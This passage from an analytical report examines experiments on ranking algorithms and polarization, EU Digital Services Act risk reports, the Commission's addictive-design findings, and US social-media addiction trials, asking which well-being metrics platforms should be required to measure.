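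The effects of individual rankings are even harder to judge. The reductions in polarization were statistically significant for "Add News" (−0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042 SD), but not for the other three rankings. However, all five estimates were negative, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary written for the public, states that the experiment can't distinguish between the rankings' effects.

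A null result rules out only the effects outside its interval. The interval for well-being excludes an improvement as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020, although the two studies asked different questions. It also excludes a rise in symptoms close to the 0.15 SD caused by hiding toxic posts. These rankings may have avoided that harm because they mostly moved or replaced posts instead of leaving gaps in people's conversations. The interval for news knowledge is more than twice as wide because five true-or-false headlines are a crude test, and a fall of 0.1 SD remains possible.

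An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. News knowledge fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats and rose by 0.047 SD among Democrats. This was one of 24 such comparisons, so it is only a reason to investigate further.

The like-minded-sources experiment was much more precise. Among its participants, it could reliably have detected a change in affective polarization of 0.019 SD, so it would almost certainly have detected one of 0.027 SD. The estimates became less certain once Nyhan and colleagues weighted the answers to represent all American Facebook users, and across their eight main outcomes they ruled out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. An effect of 0.12 SD is about 4 points on a thermometer gap with the spread found in the 2024 study, nearly three times what Stray and colleagues found. A reader who sees only the weighted result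 would think the null result much weaker than it is.

The French study of leaving Facebook reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Its Bayes factors for polarization were between 0.06 and 0.14, so the results were roughly 7 to 17 times more probable if leaving had no effect than if it had the kind of effect the researchers specified. This is positive evidence of little or no effect, which a p-value above 0.05 can't provide.

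### Effects that individual assignment cannot show

The experiment changed each participant's feed while nearly everyone else's stayed the same, so it measured the effect of one person reading different posts. A platform would want to know what happens when everybody does.

Suppose a new ranking directly lowers each user's hostility by 0.027 SD, and each unit by which a user's friends become less hostile lowers the user's own hostility by k units, because they share fewer angry posts. If everyone gets the ranking, the effects feed back on one another:

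full effect = direct effect / (1 − k)

The full effect would be 0.039 SD if k = 0.3 and 0.054 SD if k = 0.5. A few thousand participants scattered across the country have almost no treated friends, so their results contain no information about k.

The researchers think a platform that adopted the rankings would see larger effects, because their extension couldn't reach phones, where most people use social media, and because they expect journalists and politicians to write more constructively if that wins them readers. The argument about phones is strong, since reaching them would give people more of the same treatment. Changes in how journalists and politicians write could either increase or reduce the effects. A party that learned to write harsher posts for Facebook's comment-based score could also learn to put an attack inside a touching personal story, which the Perspective formula rewards.

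To capture these effects, an experimenter could assign whole communities. The cost is high because members of a community resemble one another and each new member adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each community and ρ is the share of the variation in hostility that lies between communities. With 1,000 people in each and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting 0.03 SD without baseline data would then take around 190,000 people per group, in some 190 communities. Only a platform could do this easily.

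Some of the team are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. It would let people spend years using feeds designed to reduce hostility, and use them on their phones, but people who choose such feeds are unlikely to be typical users.

### When hostility falls and user experience gets worse

Standard deviations of hostility and user experience can't be valued on a common scale, so subtracting one average from the other does not give a meaningful net harm of 0.011 SD. The benefit, if real, goes partly to people who never open the app, while the harm falls on the user. The separate rankings are more informative than the average (asterisks mark changes significant at the 5% level).

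| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |

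Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the loss in user experience. The Perspective ranking that also demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, with less than a quarter of the estimated loss. These two measures give little reason to prefer Add News, and no sign that reducing hostility has to make a feed less pleasant.

An evaluator should also ask which experiences got worse, because the index combines the Neely Center's two questions about good experiences with its two about bad ones. The paper's abstract describes the result as more reports of negative experiences, but fewer good experiences would also lower the index. If Add News showed people more reports of wars and floods, they may have ticked "bad for the world" because of the events rather than the feed. It would be more serious if they felt less connected to their friends. Stray and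 colleagues suggest that the rankings may have removed posts people valued. This could be true of Challenging Stereotypes but not of Add News, which didn't remove any posts.

The same problem arises with other pairs of measures. In the 2020 experiment, removing reshares reduced how much material people saw from untrustworthy sources, but it also reduced their knowledge of the news. A platform that tracked only source quality would have considered the change a success.

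One way to handle such conflicts is to decide before the experiment how large a loss is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. If a platform would accept a fall in user experience of up to 0.05 SD, Diverse Approval passes because its interval goes down only to −0.045, but it has no clear effect on polarization. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic narrowly fails because its interval goes down to −0.053, even though its estimated loss was small and not statistically significant. It would be sensible to test that ranking again with more people.

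## What laws and published guidance require platforms to measure

A company that tests a new ranking usually decides for itself which outcomes to measure and how large a loss to accept. But the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess a list of social harms every year and take steps to reduce them. These platforms still choose their own metrics, and most of the figures they publish are counts of removed posts or of people who use a safety tool.

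### Harms without units

Article 34 of the DSA covers four kinds of "systemic risk", which *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists as illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to civic discourse, elections and public security; and damage to public health and minors, including mental well-being. Platforms have to consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

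The law doesn't specify a unit for measuring any of these harms. A platform could assess mental well-being with a depression questionnaire, hours of use or a count of self-harm videos, and the results could easily disagree. The University of Luxembourg notes in an explainer that the DSA also doesn't define "addictive" as a legal category. The law firm Slaughter and May complains that the two articles "rely on self-incrimination", because a company that earns its money from engagement has to explain how its own product harms people. Given that conflict of interest, the firm would have expected the legislation or official guidance to describe the risks clearly.

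One of the two outside checks the DSA adds is an independent audit, which Article 37 requires each platform to pay for every year. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the first audits came out with the first risk assessments in late 2024. An auditor can check whether a company did the assessment and whether its records support what it wrote. But the law sets no limit on how much sleep a teenager may lose because of a feed, so the auditor has no benchmark for any well-being figure the company supplies.

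Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. This could let outsiders calculate figures a platform hasn't published, such as how many teenagers get long runs of diet videos, but the data won't include answers to survey questions that nobody asked. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* notes that the Commission adopted preliminary findings against TikTok on researchers' access in October 2025.

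### The numbers in two risk reports

TikTok and Facebook both published risk assessments in November 2025. These are the main figures on user safety that Chapman and Steinberg found in them.

| Report | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,619,937 EU users had filtered hashtags or keywords by March 2025 | Use of a tool |
| TikTok | 20,766 videos removed after user reports under its suicide and self-harm policy, in nine months | Removals |
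| TikTok | 57,325 videos removed after user reports under its policy on dangerous activities, in nine months | Removals |
| Facebook | 6.8 million items removed under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, in three months | Removals |
| Facebook | 98.9% of those 6.8 million found by proactive detection | How Facebook found them |

None of these figures measures whether anyone was better off. Removals of self-harm content can rise because there is more of it or because detection has improved. Fewer than 2% of TikTok's EU users had set a filter, assuming it has about 150 million users there, and the figure does not measure whether those people then saw less of what they wanted to avoid.

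TikTok also rates its risks in words. It puts the severity of "Online Engagement Risks" at Medium-High and their probability at Likely, and concludes that its safeguards lower the overall risk from Medium-High to Medium. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, objects that this single set of ratings covers extended use, social comparison, dangerous challenges and repeated exposure to similar videos. A reader can't tell how TikTok rated any one of them.

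Isola's most serious criticism is that the Medium rating draws on evidence that can't show whether TikTok's main measure against repeated exposure works. That measure, "dispersion", avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that are harmless to see once but may be harmful to see repeatedly. It only affects videos that are within the rules, whereas the rating draws on removals of videos that break them.

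A direct measure would be the number of videos on the same theme that a teenager sees in a row. Suppose that after each video about feeling worthless there is a 50% chance that the next is on the same theme. One run in 16 will then reach five videos or more. If dispersion cuts the chance to 20%, only one in 625 will. The number of removals is the same in both cases. TikTok could shorten runs by spreading the same videos over an evening, so a useful report would also give the total number each teenager saw.

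Reviewers had even less information to assess on civic discourse. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two European pro-democracy groups, examined the second round of reports from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. The reviewers found no baseline figures, no measure of how varied the political content in people's feeds was, and no amplification rates. Amplification rates could show, for example, how much more often a ranked feed displays one party's posts than a chronological feed would. The reviewers rated Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak" on whether outsiders could assess the safeguards. They credited TikTok with a clearer description of its recommender but noted that it disclosed no negative findings.

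These groups want platforms to redesign engagement-based ranking, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check whether a report contains a number. They also object that companies treat civic discourse mainly as a matter of protecting elections from "bad actors", which leaves out lawful posts that a ranking formula spreads because they start arguments. ECNL (2026), another civil-society group, also complains that TikTok gives no substantive account of how it reached its Medium rating for fundamental rights.

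The first official overview of the reports did little to raise the standard. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reported that the overview described the platforms' safeguards as effective. Liberties and EPD read it as a list of safeguards that did not assess whether they worked, and note that it explicitly offered no guidance on compliance. Their reading fits the evidence better, because the companies had not published the outcome data needed to judge whether the safeguards worked. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the European Board for Digital Services, which helped produce the overview, to examine companies' assessments critically and draw on outside research.

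### The Commission's findings on addictive design

The Commission has been more specific in its investigations. It announced these preliminary findings in 2026:

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Meta | Keeping out children under 13 |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
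| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

In the February case, the Commission accused TikTok of disregarding "important indicators of compulsive use", such as the time users spend on the app at night and how often they open it, according to *EU says TikTok must disable 'addictive' features like infinite scroll*. The Commission makes a similar charge about the time minors spend on Meta's apps at night in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

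This is as close as the Commission has come to naming metrics for well-being. Night-time use is a better proxy than total screen time because it competes directly with sleep, but it doesn't distinguish between an app that keeps an anxious teenager awake at 2am and one that helps her reach a friend. The Commission has not published a level at which either indicator becomes unacceptable.

The Commission also judged safeguards by their effects. Meta offers time-management tools and switches some of them on by default for teenagers, but the Commission found that users can easily dismiss them and that they don't meaningfully reduce use. By this standard, a high adoption rate is not enough to show that a safeguard works. The Commission applied the same reasoning to recommendations in its November finding. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the harm as "endless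 and repeated exposure" to videos about subjects such as sadness or body image, so a platform would have to study the sequence of videos people see.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion. As of early December 2026, the findings on addictive design and rabbit holes are still preliminary, and the companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply before it makes a final decision. A separate case about TikTok and elections began in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. It concerns whether TikTok did enough to stop people from manipulating its recommender. The digital-rights group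 EFF notes that TikTok's risk report had included eight pages on elections and civic discourse.

### What the American trials revealed

In the United States, people who say a platform injured them can sue, and the courts can make the company hand over internal documents. About 1,600 plaintiffs, including more than 350 families and 250 school districts, joined proceedings in Los Angeles against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. TikTok and Snap settled the first case just before trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a New Mexico verdict came a day earlier.

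The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported the companies' appeal in July.

Plaintiffs' experts in the California and federal cases relied heavily on the companies' own measurements. Chapman and Steinberg compared those measurements with the European risk reports.

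| Company | Internal measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Over six hours a day, labelled "objective harmful usage" | Top 1% of users |
| TikTok | Active between midnight and 5am | 19% of users aged 13–15, 25% of those aged 16–17 |
| Instagram | At least one sign of problematic late-night use, such as many sessions under 15 seconds | 11.7% of US teenage users, about 1.5 million |
| Instagram | Felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked | 38% of those surveyed in nine countries |
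| Facebook | Reported problematic use themselves | Over 12% of users worldwide |

The companies had also measured whether their safeguards worked. TikTok's managers would accept a fall of up to 5% in time spent on the app from its screen-time tools. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, and 5% of 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. In an experiment with the tools, minors' use fell by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok's European risk report lacks results of this kind. The 5% limit shows that a company can measure a harm without committing to reduce it by much.

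Under another document, a change to Meta's ranking could worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population. On its face, as Chapman and Steinberg write, Meta tolerated more harm to teenagers. Meta could also have set the wider limit because of noise. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so if teenagers were about a sixth of users, their limit would need to be roughly 2.4 times as wide to keep the rate of false alarms the same. Even if that was the reason, teenagers would have had weaker protection.

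Some of the figures from these filings are doubtful. One is that nearly 9 million American minors, 13% of the total, used TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day. That implies 69 million users under 18, which is almost every child in the country, including babies. Chapman and Steinberg also presume that 10 million people who used TikTok for over six hours a day were American minors, which can't be true if fewer than 9 million minors used it for more than 3.5 hours. If those 10 million are the top 1%, the figure probably covers TikTok's users worldwide.

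A misplaced percentage sign may explain another figure. One filing reports that 0.38% of young American Instagram users were under parental supervision in March 2025, while a table in an expert's report apparently gives 0.0038% for parental controls that month. These may be the same result, since 0.38% written as a fraction is 0.0038. The claim that 0.029% of users tapped "Not Interested" comes from the same table, so the correct figure could be 2.9%. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present other evidence. Neither point accounts for the night-time figures, but both are good reasons to want the original data.

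### Addiction on a scale and causation in court

The two sides also disagree about whether heavy use amounts to addiction. In Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), Mike Masnick describes a study of adult Instagram users. About 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on a scale based on clinical criteria, but 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted when asked directly. Masnick concludes that people greatly overestimate their addiction.

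Someone with a bad habit may lose sleep without meeting the clinical criteria, so the 2% is too low as a count of people with a problem. The 18% may be too high, because it includes people who use the word "addiction" loosely. The sample also had no children, who are at the centre of the trials. In a second experiment, people who first read a warning about addiction felt less in control of their use and recalled more failed attempts to cut back. Asking about "addiction" in a survey may therefore worsen the problem it is meant to measure.

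A plaintiff has to prove both general causation, meaning that a product can cause an injury like hers, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in her case. In Los Angeles, the companies asked the judge to keep the plaintiffs' experts' opinions on general causation from the jury as speculative, but the case still reached a verdict. California's usual test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so a company can be liable even if illness or family trouble contributed too.

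Statistics about groups can't settle the second question. TikTok staff had discussed research in which minors who spent over three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, experts sometimes convert a relative risk into a probability that the exposure caused a given person's illness:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

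Suppose 20 of every 100 heavy users of social media are depressed, compared with 10 of every 100 light users. The relative risk is 2. If social media causes the whole difference, 10 of the 20 depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway, so the probability that social media caused any one of the 20 cases is 50%, just short of "more likely than not". If half of the extra cases are instead unhappy teenagers who turned to their phones, 15 of the 20 would have been depressed anyway. The causal relative risk is then about 1.33, and the probability falls to 25%.

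A jury also hears about one person's history, such as when her symptoms started and what she was watching, and this can greatly raise or lower that probability. The verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, but it doesn't show how common serious harm is because it concerns only one young woman.

### Who chooses the measures

Published guidance offers several other ways to choose metrics. *Better Feeds*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025, calls for transparency about how algorithms work, protective default settings and publicly audited assessments of their long-term effects. The institute recommends keeping holdout groups for at least 12 months. It acknowledges that this is hard for small services, which can spare few users for a holdout, and that even a large platform can run only so many at once. (Chapman and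 Steinberg work at the same institute, so their criticism of the risk reports and this proposal are not independent.)

Developers who follow IEEE 7010, a voluntary 2020 standard from the engineering association IEEE, identify the people their AI system may affect, consult them, and choose well-being indicators from areas such as health, community and satisfaction with life. They then collect data over time and use the results to improve the system. These broad indicators cover more of well-being than screen time does, but a change in ranking may barely affect them, as Facebook's survey of 100,000 users showed.

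*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists values to consider before choosing what to measure, and gives example metrics for each. Stray and colleagues started the list from four existing collections, including IEEE's well-being metrics and a large user-research project by the BBC. They added ideas from other traditions, such as African philosophies that emphasise bonds between people. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, then rated how important each value was for a type of recommender and discussed the list at a workshop.

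| Approach | Who picks the measures | Say for affected people | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Consultation, with no visible effect on the reports | Risk report and audit, minus confidential parts |
| *Better Feeds* | The platform, subject to audit | Choices about their own feeds | How the algorithm works and its long-term effects |
| IEEE 7010 | The developer | Consultation before and during measurement | Whatever the developer decides |
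| Stray and colleagues | Researchers and about 40 experts | Indirect, through earlier user research | The full list of values and example metrics |

None of these approaches gives ordinary users the final say. Liberties and EPD, the source for the entry on consultation under the DSA, found no traceable evidence that stakeholders' input had changed a platform's safeguards. Several of Stray's co-authors on the synthesis worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, which gave the group practical knowledge but also gave companies a voice that teenagers and their parents did not have.

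Besides the wording of questions, affected people could choose what platforms measure. A panel of randomly selected users and non-users could decide which harms a platform must track and how large a loss in one outcome is acceptable for a gain in another, while statisticians decide how to measure the harms. Stray and colleagues mention this kind of deliberation as a possible method. It would suit trade-offs that experts can't settle, such as whether a feed should withhold diet videos from someone who seems to have an eating disorder but asks to see them.

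### Objections to required metrics

Under Goodhart's law, a metric that regulators enforce is likely to lose some of its usefulness. If a law limited the share of teenagers who are active after midnight, a platform would have a reason to classify users of uncertain age as adults. TikTok's internal figures for users under 15 already depend on predicted age. Regulators could make metrics harder to game by combining logs with surveys that the platform doesn't run, and by changing some of the measures each year while keeping others for comparison. Letting companies choose the metrics doesn't prevent gaming either, since a company can publish the numbers that already look good.

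Disclosure may also discourage research. Many of the most damaging figures in the American cases come from the companies' own studies, and Project Mercury, Meta's study of people leaving Facebook, ended up in a court filing. A company that never asks teenagers about their sleep has no survey results that could be used against it in court. This is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits and leaks, because they punish companies that study the harms of their products.

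A duty to measure can reverse that incentive if it applies to every large platform. The Commission treated TikTok's and Meta's failure to consider night-time use as part of the breach, so not knowing about a harm is also risky under the DSA. But it accused Meta of disregarding *available* information, and a company could respond by making less information available. A short list of compulsory measurements would remove that option, especially if regulators penalised companies for hiding or ignoring a bad result rather than for finding one.

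The third objection is that governments should not decide what counts as good content. The columnist Nunes argues that people's relationship with technology should rest on personal responsibility, and that competition and innovation can deal with the problems. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legal basis for the finding against Meta, which included a call for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender.

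That demand goes beyond measurement, and a government could require the numbers without it. Officials can require a report on how many teenagers are on an app at 3am, or how many users regret their last session, without rating any posts. Civic discourse is harder, because someone has to define the categories behind any measure of diversity or news quality. Politics can affect those choices even when companies make them. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* describes how several American companies changed how they framed hate speech, misinformation and diversity in their 2025 reports, reflecting political changes at home.

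Platforms could publish results under several definitions of misinformation. Facebook, for example, could report what share of views of vaccine links went to flagged links, to low-credibility sites, and to unflagged stories implying that vaccines are harmful. Readers who disagree about what counts as misinformation could then find the figure they consider relevant and see how much the results depend on the definition.
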